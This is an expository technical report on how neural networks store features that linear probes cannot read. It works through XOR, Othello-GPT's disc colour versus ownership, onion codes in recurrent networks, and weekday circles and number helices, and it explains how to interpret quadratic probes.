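# Nonlinear features that linear probes miss, and how to find representations in networks trained on modular arithmetic

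## Features, linear probes and modular addition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies and adds them using its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is the layer's activation, a vector h of d numbers, where d is the layer's width. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, but nobody specifies how the activations encode what the network computes between input and output. Interpretability research tries to recover that encoding.

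Much of this research assumes that a network stores each concept along a straight line in activation space, so that a weighted sum of the d activations is enough to read it. This assumption holds often enough to be very useful, but it fails often enough that a linear probe's failure to find a concept doesn't show that the concept is missing. Small networks trained on modular addition are useful for studying these failures because researchers can write down in advance the right answers and several ways to compute them.

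### Activations, features and probes

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function from inputs to numbers. It might be 1 when a text is a question and 0 otherwise, or it might measure how positive the tone is. A feature in this sense depends only on the text, whether or not any network encodes it. This report uses the term more narrowly, to mean a property of the input that a network's activations encode. We therefore need an experiment, usually a probe, to decide whether a given property is a feature of a given network.

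To build a probe, a researcher runs a trained network, with its weights fixed, on many inputs for which the property is already known, and records the activation h each time. The researcher then fits a second, much smaller model to predict the property from h. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "probe" to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the intermediate layers of networks to see how much information could easily be read from each layer.

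A linear probe has the form Wh + b. For a yes-or-no property W is a single row of d weights, and the probe computes

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and answers yes when the total is above zero. The weights pick out a direction in activation space, and the total measures how far along that direction the activation lies. The points where the total is exactly zero form a flat boundary, which is a line when d = 2 and a plane when d = 3. For a property with K possible values W has K rows, and the row with the highest total gives the answer. For a numerical property, such as a year, the total itself is the prediction. A nonlinear probe may also multiply activations by one another, or pass them through a small neural network of its own.

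Researchers fit the probe on some inputs and score it on held-out inputs. They do this because a linear probe on 512 activations has 512 weights and a constant to adjust, so with only 400 examples it can fit almost any labels, even random ones.

The simplest score is held-out accuracy, the share of held-out inputs that the probe classifies correctly. Accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95 of 100 inputs lack the property, a probe that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. AUC (area under the curve, where the curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate) avoids this problem. It is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher total than a random negative one. Suppose three positives get totals of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two negatives get 0.5 and 0.2. The positive has the higher total in five of the six possible pairs, all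 except 0.3 and 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. The constant b doesn't affect AUC because it shifts every total equally.

### Four points that no line can separate

The smallest example of a property that no linear probe can detect involves only two activations. Let h₁ and h₂ each be 0 or 1, and let the property be present when exactly one of them is 1. This property is called "exclusive or" (XOR).

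| h₁ | h₂ | Property | h₁h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | absent | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | present | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | present | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | absent | 1 | 0 |

The two numbers determine the answer, but no choice of w₁, w₂ and b gives a correct probe. A correct probe would need w₂ + b and w₁ + b both above zero, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, would be above zero. It would also need b and w₁ + w₂ + b both at or below zero, but these have the same sum, which is a contradiction. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, with the positive points on one diagonal and the negative points on the other. Because the diagonals cross, no straight line can separate the two pairs.

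Every linear probe on these four points has an AUC of exactly 0.5, so it ranks positive points above negative ones no better than chance. A probe scores (1, 0) above (0, 0) only if w₁ is positive, and (0, 1) above (1, 1) only if w₁ is negative, so whenever it gets one of these comparisons right, it gets the other wrong. The remaining two comparisons depend on w₂ in the same way. A weight of zero produces ties, which count as half. Accuracy can hide this failure, because a line that cuts off a single corner classifies three of the four points correctly, and 75% might look like partial success to someone who did not know how the data arose.

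Adding the product h₁h₂ as a third coordinate lets a linear probe detect the property without error. The last column of the table, which is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, is a weighted sum of h₁, h₂ and h₁h₂. Geometrically, the product lifts the point (1, 1) out of the original plane and leaves the other three points in it, so a new plane can separate the positives from the negatives. This probe is linear in the three coordinates but quadratic in h₁ and h₂, so it is a nonlinear probe of the activation. The activation itself is unchanged, so the first probe failed only because it was restricted to linear functions of h₁ and h₂.

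### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Its current form owes most to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), in which each feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the given input. A familiar example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

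Elhage and colleagues also gave a reason to expect linear features. A neuron in the next layer first takes a weighted sum, so it can pick up a linearly stored feature in one step, whereas a feature stored like XOR takes extra computation to recover. They accepted that nonlinear storage was possible and offered only as an intuition that it would generally be inefficient for networks. They also noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. In the XOR example, the representation is linear if the features are h₁ and h₂, and nonlinear if the feature is whether they differ.

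Some researchers state the hypothesis more strongly than others. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form, in which networks represent as directions some or many of the features they use, from a strong form, in which they represent all or the vast majority this way. He thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding many linear features is poor evidence that there is nothing else to find. That seems right, since researchers who search with linear tools will mostly find linear features.

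The two forms also differ in how one could refute them. A single well-established exception refutes the "all" version, and Lee and colleagues list several, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Refuting the "vast majority" version would require counting features, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that. The weak form is harder still to refute, because its defender can always reply that the exception was not among the "some".

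A layer can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. This works when few features are active on any one input, because the overlaps then add only a little noise to the reading of each feature.

Superposition represents every feature as a direction, so it is compatible with even the strong form. But storing features linearly does not guarantee that a linear probe can read them accurately. When a probe reads one feature from a sum of many, its output also includes a contribution from every other active feature whose direction is not at right angles to the probe's weights. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. Classical results show that a nonlinear decoder can recover all of them from a width of order k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs a width at least of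 order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that order k² log m suffices. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the width that a nonlinear decoder needs and nearly quadruples the width that linear probes need.

At widths between those two, every feature has its own direction and a nonlinear decoder can recover them all, but no set of linear probes can do so within the allowed error. These are worst-case results that cover every possible combination of k active features, while a probe in practice only has to handle the combinations that occur. Still, they mean that a feature can be stored linearly even when a linear probe fails to recover it.

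### What a claim of linearity has to name

Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers containing the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They complain that many of these papers cite the hypothesis as if it were established in general, when the results behind it come from different networks, layers and concepts. They propose that any claim of linearity must name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset.

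Each of the four can change the answer. GloVe, an early set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one collection of analogy questions and below 30% on a larger one, using the same vectors and arithmetic. In language models, linear probes for sentiment work best in the middle layers and worse towards the end.

Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the feature is defined, as in a network that learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes trained to distinguish white stones from black in its activations scored only 62–75%. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, linear probes reached 99%. A stone is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move, so colour is an XOR-like combination of ownership and turn. If the network stores ownership along a direction,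 that would explain why linear probes for colour did poorly.

Under the formal version of the proposal, a feature is linearly represented at a layer if, for some W and b, the average error of Wh + b over the dataset is at most a tolerance ε. When error is measured as the share of wrong answers, this sets a minimum accuracy of 1 − ε. With a tolerance of 25%, the XOR property would count as linearly represented even though its AUC is 0.5. Any claim that a feature is linearly represented should therefore include the tolerance and the score that a probe with no information would get.

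Lee and colleagues also ask authors to say whether they are making a claim about formation or about use. A claim about formation concerns the path from input to activation, and means that a probe can read the feature out of the layer. A claim about use concerns the path from activation to output, and means that later layers rely on the feature, so that changing it in the activation changes the output accordingly. A good probe score supports only a claim about formation. For instance, in a network that adds two numbers, a probe may be able to read from an early layer whether the first number is even simply because the layer still contains that number, even if no later layer uses its evenness. Testing use requires an intervention, in which the researcher alters the activation and observes the output.

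### Addition modulo p

Testing these ideas requires a network whose features researchers can work out independently, which is rarely possible with a language model. They usually use networks trained on modular addition instead. (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so (3 + 5) mod 7 = 1. Hours on a clock add the same way, with p = 12. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and gives a score to each of the p possible answers. Its prediction is the answer with the highest score.

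In the best-known version, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) used p = 113 and trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call grokking. A network that had only memorised its training pairs could not have scored so well on unseen ones, so this network must have learned some general method.

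Modular addition is also relevant because no linear model can solve it. When p = 2, (a + b) mod 2 is XOR, and larger values of p are no easier for a linear model. The network receives each number as a "one-hot" vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a single 1 marking the number. A linear model therefore scores each possible answer by adding a term that depends only on a, a term that depends only on b, and a constant. Summed over all p² inputs, the scores for the correct answer equal the scores for the answer that is one too high, because for each fixed a, both answers run through all p possibilities exactly once as b varies, and the same holds for each fixed b as a varies. The correct answer therefore cannot have the higher score on every input. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, give this lack of linear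 separability as one reason why modular addition became a standard testbed for interpretability.

The other advantages fit the four-part definition well. The dataset can be complete, because a researcher can run a network on all 12,769 pairs in moments and tabulate every activation, leaving no untested inputs. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also do most of their training on the full table, with p = 23 and hence 529 pairs, because training is steadier and the finished network is easier to interpret. This leaves no unseen pairs for testing, and they study training with a train/test split separately.

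The features can be exact too, because people can write candidate algorithms down as formulas. The method taught in school is to compute s = a + b and subtract p if s is at least p. A network that worked this way should contain two intermediate variables, the sum s and whether s is at least p, each with a definite value for each of the 12,769 inputs. A lookup table would need neither. The networks that researchers have reverse-engineered instead place the numbers around a circle and use sines and cosines of their angles, which gives equally definite intermediate variables. So a researcher can list the variables each algorithm should produce at each layer, probe for them, and intervene on them.

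Results from such a network concern one small model and one artificial dataset, so by the survey's own standard they need a fresh test before they can be applied to a language model. Having the formulas also doesn't settle every question about the small model. For example, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-examined trained networks that an earlier team had published as examples of two different algorithms, and concluded that both kinds used the same algorithm.

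## How networks store concepts that a linear probe cannot read

A linear probe fails on the XOR property because the rule that recovers it is curved, so taking more weighted sums of h₁ and h₂ doesn't help. Other features spread over a flat subspace of two or more dimensions instead of lying along a single direction, but a linear probe with several rows can still read them without error. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models place the days of the week in a circle. An early version of their paper started an argument about whether this counts as nonlinear. They answered that the circle is linear in that it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and nonlinear only in that it doesn't fit in one dimension.

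| Form of storage | Formula | What a linear probe recovers | What recovers the property fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from zero | present when x is far from 0 on either side | nothing, if x is symmetric about 0 | x² |
| Product, or XOR | sign of xy | nothing, if all four sign combinations are equally common | xy |
| Onion code | sum of token vectors, each at its position's scale | mainly the token with the largest scale | removing one token at a time |
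| Circle of n values | (cos 2πt/n, sin 2πt/n) | t, using n rows | the same n rows |
| Helix with period T | (a, cos 2πa/T, sin 2πa/T) | a, and its remainder after division by T | the same linear coordinates |

Reading distance from zero, products or onion codes requires a nonlinear probe. A linear probe can read circles and helices if it uses more than one dimension, although some properties of the numbers on a circle still require a nonlinear probe.

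### Eight numbers on a circle

Suppose a network stores a whole number t from 0 to 7 at the point (cos 2πt/8, sin 2πt/8). If a probe has eight rows, and row s is the point for the number s, then row s outputs cos(2π(t − s)/8). This is 1 when s = t and at most 0.71 otherwise, so picking the row with the largest output always identifies t.

A linear probe for whether t is even can get at most five of the eight points right. Even and odd numbers alternate around the circle, and a straight line cuts the circle into two arcs. If each arc contains an even number of points, half the points in each arc are even, so the probe gets four right. If each arc contains an odd number of points, one arc has one extra even number and the other has one extra odd number, so the probe can get five right.

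The linear probe does even worse on AUC, scoring exactly 0.5. The numbers t and t + 4 have the same parity and lie opposite each other on the circle, so their projections onto any direction are negatives of each other. Whenever the probe correctly ranks an even number above an odd one, it therefore ranks the points opposite them in the wrong order. A quadratic probe's boundary can be an ellipse or a hyperbola, but it crosses the circle at most four times, so the probe gets at most six of the eight points right. Only a probe with fourth-degree terms in the coordinates can get all eight.

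So a linear probe can read t perfectly from this activation but can't read parity, even though t determines parity. The parity probe lacks the nonlinear step of picking the largest of eight outputs.

The result also depends on the frequency at which the network stores t. At frequency 4, the coordinates are cos(2π·4t/8) and sin(2π·4t/8). The cosine is +1 for every even number and −1 for every odd one, and the sine is always 0, so a linear probe can read parity from the cosine alone. But the eight values of t now share only two points, so parity is the only information about t that remains. If a network stored t at both frequencies, linear probes could read both t and parity. Networks trained on modular addition do store numbers at several frequencies.

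### Distance from zero

Suppose one activation x takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, and a property is present at −3 and 3. A linear probe can only rank inputs from low x to high x or the reverse. Either way, one of the two values with the property ranks first and the other ranks last, so the probe's AUC is 0.5, although a threshold at 2 still classifies three of the four values correctly. Adding x² as a coordinate lets a linear probe separate the two cases, because x² is 9 when the property is present and 1 when it is absent.

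Clear examples of this form in trained networks are hard to find. Lee and colleagues' table of reported encodings has no entry for distance from zero. A recent result on the weekday circle comes close. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave language models sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly the sentence favoured one day. The activations stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days, and moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. When the sentence favoured neither day, their average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when it was certain.

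Within that plane, certainty is the distance from the centre, √(x² + y²). Moving in a direction that increases certainty about Monday decreases certainty about a day on the opposite side, so no single direction measures certainty for all seven days. But the rest of the activation may also encode certainty linearly. Engels and colleagues found that the points for days in GPT-2 form something more like a cone, where distance from the centre grows along another dimension. A linear probe can read that distance by measuring position along the extra dimension.

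### The Othello dispute

The best-known example of a product is disc colour in the Othello network, and researchers first took it as evidence of a nonlinear representation. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer of width 512, to predict a legal next move, using 20 million lists of random legal moves. Its input never included the board, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time after training, compared with 93.29% before.

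They then trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, which is not much better than their lowest error of 26.7% on a network with random weights. Small neural networks used as probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. These nonlinear probes had an error of at least 25.4% on the random network, so most of their success must have depended on something Othello-GPT had learned.

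Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this representation. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then checked whether the network's predicted moves matched the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. They concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

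*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) introduced the "mine" and "yours" labels, using the same trained network. These labels suit the task because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move. Linear probes for them reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, slightly above the 98.7% nonlinear probes had reached for colour.

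If colour c, ownership m and turn τ are each written as 1 or −1, the XOR-like rule for colour becomes the product c = mτ. A nonlinear probe can compute this product from the linear features for m and τ, but a linear probe can't.

A linear probe for colour can still recognise empty squares, which accounts for most of its score. Li and colleagues report that answering "empty" for every square would be wrong about 47% of the time. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would therefore score about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%. The linear probes for colour scored 75% in one study and just under 80% in the other, so they seem to have learned very little about colour. If the dataset had contained only positions with black to move, τ would have been constant and colour would have equalled ownership, so the same linear probe should have succeeded.

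The new labels also made a simpler intervention possible. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activation at each layer. This produced 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the gradient method's 0.12. They also found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions, attended only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's, as one would expect if the network computes ownership directly.

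The network's representation of the board only partly explains its play. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right at a layer before the one where the probes first read the full board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggested that it also has simpler ways to find a legal move when few squares are empty.

Later work has supported the linear account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a 2023 study of Othello-GPT, found that a linear probe with the ownership labels works even when the network has only one layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the game and report that all of them learned the board layout and had very similar board features. This makes it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one network, but it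 doesn't show on its own whether the features are linear.

### What the relabelling weakens

For black and white, the probe gap (the nonlinear probe's held-out score minus the linear probe's) was about 24 points. Such a gap shows that the labelled property is a nonlinear function of the activation. Li and colleagues inferred that the network's own representation was also nonlinear, but the relabelling showed that this didn't follow. The probe may be computing the property from linear features that the network uses for something else. Any claim of nonlinear storage that rests only on a probe gap has the same weakness, because other labels might close the gap.

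Much like Elhage and colleagues before them, Nanda and colleagues concluded that linearity depends on what one counts as the features. Their example was a network that calculates gravity, in which one neuron holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron's value is nonlinear in distance but linear in squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, so they thought that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

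I think this goes slightly too far as a guide to experiments, since interventions can favour one description over another.

In Othello-GPT, adding one fixed vector for "mine" changed the moves as expected if the network stores each disc as "mine" or "yours". No fixed vector for "black" could do the same, because a black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's.

Relabelling isn't a problem for the day and month circles, because they can be found without a nonlinear probe. Onion codes are a harder case, and the researchers who found them tried other labels.

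### Onion codes in recurrent networks

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks to memorise and then repeat a list of up to nine random tokens drawn from a set of 30. A GRU reads one token at a time and updates a single activation, which must hold the whole list when the list ends. While repeating the list, the network receives each token it produces as its next input.

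A toy network with a single activation shows how an onion code works. Token A is +1 and token B is −1. The network multiplies the first token by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.16, then adds the results, so it stores the list A, B, B as 1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44. The total is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting its contribution of 1 leaves −0.56, which is negative, so the second token is B. Subtracting its contribution of −0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third token is also B. This works because each token's contribution is larger in magnitude than those of all later tokens combined.

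A linear probe can only put a threshold on the total. Over the eight possible lists of three tokens, the best threshold for each token identifies the first token correctly in all eight, the second in six and the third in only five. These different scales are the layers of the onion, and any one direction mixes all of them.

In a real GRU each token has its own vector, and its position determines the scale. To test this, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector E for each token and a scale s for each position j, and replaced one token with another by changing the activation h to

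h + s_j (E[new] − E[old]), where s_j = gγʲ + βj + b.

Here g, γ, β and b are learned separately for each dimension of the activation. The intervention succeeds if the network then repeats the list with only that token changed. They compared this with two linear interventions. In the first, they searched for a separate linear subspace for each position and copied its contents from another list's activation. In the second, they did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of the interventions and of ordinary probes on the same networks.

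| Width | Linear intervention, single tokens | Linear intervention, pairs | Onion intervention | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 | 1 | 2 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 | 1 | 4 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 | 31 | 55 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 | 89 | 98 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 | 100 |

The networks of width 48 and 64 repeated 95% and 97% of lists correctly, so they must have stored the tokens. Both linear interventions failed on these networks, but the onion intervention worked. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential change in scale, the onion intervention's accuracy fell to 21%.

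The search over pairs was in effect a relabelling, like the switch from colour to ownership in Othello. With the new labels, the linear account worked at width 256 and partly at 128, but still failed at 48 and 64. Nobody can try every possible relabelling, so a linear description of the small networks might still exist. But the task requires the network to output individual tokens, so it is hard to dismiss them as the wrong labels.

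The linear interventions could also have failed because the search method was weak. To check, the researchers trained GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs while repeating the list, and so couldn't peel off one token at a time. At width 64, the intervention on pairs succeeded 95% of the time in these GRUs, and a linear probe scored 89%. The method could therefore find linear subspaces in a network that small, and the onion code appeared only when the network had the feedback needed to read it.

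Comparing a nonlinear probe with a linear one can miss nonlinear storage. At width 64, the nonlinear probe scored only 4%, three points above the linear probe, and a researcher who ran just these two might have concluded that the tokens weren't there. But a probe designed to remove one token at a time scored 97%. The nonlinear probe was an ordinary small neural network, which evidently can't detect every kind of curved feature.

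There are good reasons not to generalise far from this case. The onion intervention also works on the widest networks, which have clean linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. The code suits a list that the network reads back in order, but would be a poor way to store facts that it needs in any order. Csordás and colleagues thought that transformers might learn something similar, because transformers also have to fit many features into limited width, but didn't test this. GRUs are still the only networks listed with an onion code in the table that Lee and colleagues published in 2026.

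### Circles for days and months

Two one-dimensional features together occupy two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell such a pair from a genuinely two-dimensional feature. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Independence means that knowing one part tells you nothing about the other, as might be roughly true of a place's latitude and longitude. Separate directions for different breeds of dog are an example of parts that are never active together. A feature that doesn't split in either way is irreducible.

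A circle is irreducible. If x = cos θ and y = sin θ, then knowing x leaves only two possible values for y, so the coordinates are dependent, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. The coordinates also aren't active at separate times, since both are nonzero at almost every angle. Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information (a measure of how much one part reveals about the other) over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around zero along some direction. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

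They looked for candidates with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Two dictionary vectors could span a circle, but both would have to be active for almost every point. Training penalises active vectors, so the autoencoder tends to learn many vectors spread around the circle, each covering a small part of it. Each vector is similar to its neighbours, so grouping the dictionary by similarity should put them all in one cluster. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and scored the result.

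In GPT-2 this produced 1,000 clusters. They included circles for days of the week (ranked 9th on a combination of the two scores), years of the twentieth century (15th) and months (28th). A different way of combining the scores moved months down to 105th, so the ranking is more useful for choosing which clusters to inspect than as a test. Engels and colleagues didn't know why they had found so few other interpretable examples.

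They then tested whether larger models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too.

For the intervention, they fitted a linear probe to predict cos(2πt/7) and sin(2πt/7) from the activation at the day's name. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation did. In Mistral, they also moved the activation to points throughout the plane, including well inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that the model reads the day from the angle.

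The plane that the autoencoder found without labels worked nearly as well as the fitted probe. At layer 8 of Mistral, intervening on the plane changed the difference between the scores of the old and new answers to −2.01 on average, compared with −2.58 for the probe (more negative means a stronger effect). The plane also transferred better to layer 6, where it gave −2.32, while the probe fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

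### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues retested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and concluded that the circle is better described as seven separate points.

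They reproduced the shifts but found them small. In Llama, stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the day about as far. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. So the model stores the time of day linearly, but in a different direction.

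When the researchers moved an early-layer activation around the circle of days at a steady speed, the later layers changed in seven steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. An earlier study found smooth changes, but it intervened close to the output, where later layers have little chance to sharpen the differences. Gupta and colleagues caution that they don't fully understand why some regions are less sensitive than others, and that the scores for weekday words account for a good part of the pattern. The evidence from clock times seems stronger to me than the evidence from sensitivity because it tests a specific claim about what the gaps mean.

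A linear probe with seven rows can easily identify the day from seven separate points. The retest is therefore still consistent with the two-dimensional arrangement and rules out only the idea that the arcs carry intermediate values.

Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sheridan Feucht and others, which found that a model can represent cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle to compute. According to that paper's title, Llama reasons about these concepts with base-10 addition. This is compatible with the earlier interventions. Moving the activation to another day changes the starting day that later layers receive, but it doesn't show that those layers find the answer by rotating around the circle.

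### A helix for numbers

A circle can't distinguish numbers that differ by a full turn. Adding a coordinate that grows with the number stretches the circle into a helix:

(a, cos 2πa/T, sin 2πa/T).

With T = 10, for example, 23 and 83 lie at the same angle because they end in the same digit, but they differ in the first coordinate. A one-row linear probe can read the number's size from that coordinate, and a ten-row probe can read its last digit from the other two. Parity is harder, as it was with the eight points. A line through the circle classifies at most six of the ten positions correctly, but a coordinate with T = 2 would give parity directly.

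Lee and colleagues list Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark's 2025 study, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, as the source for this form. The study reported spirals, or helices, for the numbers in two-digit addition problems in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Other researchers have since reported a spiral for the periodic table in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Lee and colleagues count spirals as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis, which is correct if a feature has to be a single direction. But under the looser definition that Engels and colleagues adopted for circles, a helix is linear, because it lies in three ordinary dimensions and a probe can find it with a linear readout.

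### Place coordinates

Studies disagree on whether nonlinear probes read the locations of places from language models better than linear probes do. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a linear probe could read latitude and longitude from the activations of Llama 2 models. According to later researchers, they also reported that nonlinear probes did no better. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, found that nonlinear probes did do better in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion.

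Chen and colleagues gave each model the names of cities in 100 countries and averaged the activations over all tokens in the prompt. Linear probes recovered a recognisable map, but small neural network probes predicted the cities' coordinates more accurately in both models, with a larger improvement in GPT-Neo. Most of the improvement came from the first few layers and neurons added to the probe, and then the error levelled off.

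Both results may be right, since they come from different models and prompts. Longitude could also produce a probe gap by itself, because places at 179° east and 179° west are close together, but a linear probe has to give them outputs of 179 and −179. To address this, Chen and colleagues trained some probes to minimise distance over the Earth's surface. This improved the maps, but these probes still had to output a latitude and a longitude.

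A point on a globe has Cartesian coordinates x, y and z, and longitude is a nonlinear function of them. If a model stored those three coordinates linearly, a nonlinear probe for longitude would do better than a linear one, much as nonlinear probes for colour did in Othello-GPT. Training linear probes for the three coordinates would test whether this explains the nonlinear probe's advantage.

Chen and colleagues also changed GPT-Neo's activations to test whether it uses location when naming a city's country. Changes that moved a probe's prediction towards the city's true coordinates raised accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, while changes that moved it away reduced accuracy to nearly zero. This suggests that the model relies on something connected with location, although a large enough change in a harmful direction might also damage the activation in other ways. The experiment doesn't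 show whether the model stores location in a linear or a curved form. Lee and colleagues' 2026 table lists place coordinates as linear in Llama 2 and Pythia, and has no entry for them in DeBERTa-v2 or GPT-Neo.

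## Detecting a nonlinear feature with probes

The studies of Othello-GPT and of GRUs both compared a linear probe with a nonlinear one. To compare them fairly, a researcher trains both probes on the same activations and scores them on the same held-out inputs. If the nonlinear probe scores much higher, the activations determine the property, but no weighted sum of them predicts it well. If both probes score near chance, the property may be absent, or the nonlinear probe may be the wrong kind, as it was for the onion code.

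A small neural network is a sensible first choice of nonlinear probe because it can fit many curves. But its weights are hard to interpret, so a high score reveals little about how the activations are arranged. The next step is to find the simplest nonlinear probe that scores about as well. If a probe needs only squares and products of activations, its fitted coefficients describe the geometry directly.

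### Reading a quadratic probe

A quadratic probe computes the score

xᵀAx + wᵀx + b.

Here x is a list of n coordinates, either the activation itself or a shorter list computed from it. wᵀx + b is an ordinary linear probe. The n × n matrix A holds the weights for the squares and products of coordinates. Since A₁₂ and A₂₁ both multiply x₁x₂, we can set them equal, and doing the same for every such pair makes A symmetric. With two coordinates, xᵀAx is then A₁₁x₁² + 2A₁₂x₁x₂ + A₂₂x₂².

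A symmetric matrix has n eigenvectors q₁, …, q_n, which are directions at right angles to one another, and each has a number called its eigenvalue, λ. Measured along these directions, the products disappear and only squares remain:

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(q₂ᵀx)² + … + λ_n(q_nᵀx)².

The term q₁ᵀx is the position of x along q₁. If λ₁ is positive, this part of the score rises as x moves away from zero along q₁ in either direction, and if λ₁ is negative, it falls. If λ₁ is close to zero, the quadratic part barely changes along that direction. The eigenvalues therefore depend on how the network stores the feature.

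| Form of storage | Quadratic part | Nonzero eigenvalues of A |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from zero | x₁² | 1 |
| Product, or XOR | x₁x₂ | ½ along (1, 1) and −½ along (1, −1) |
| Distance from the centre of a plane | x₁² + x₂² | 1 and 1 |

If all the eigenvalues have the same sign, the boundary is an ellipse (or an ellipsoid in more dimensions) with one class inside it. If the signs are mixed, the boundary is a hyperbola (or a hyperboloid in more dimensions). If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the boundary is close to a pair of parallel planes, with one class between them.

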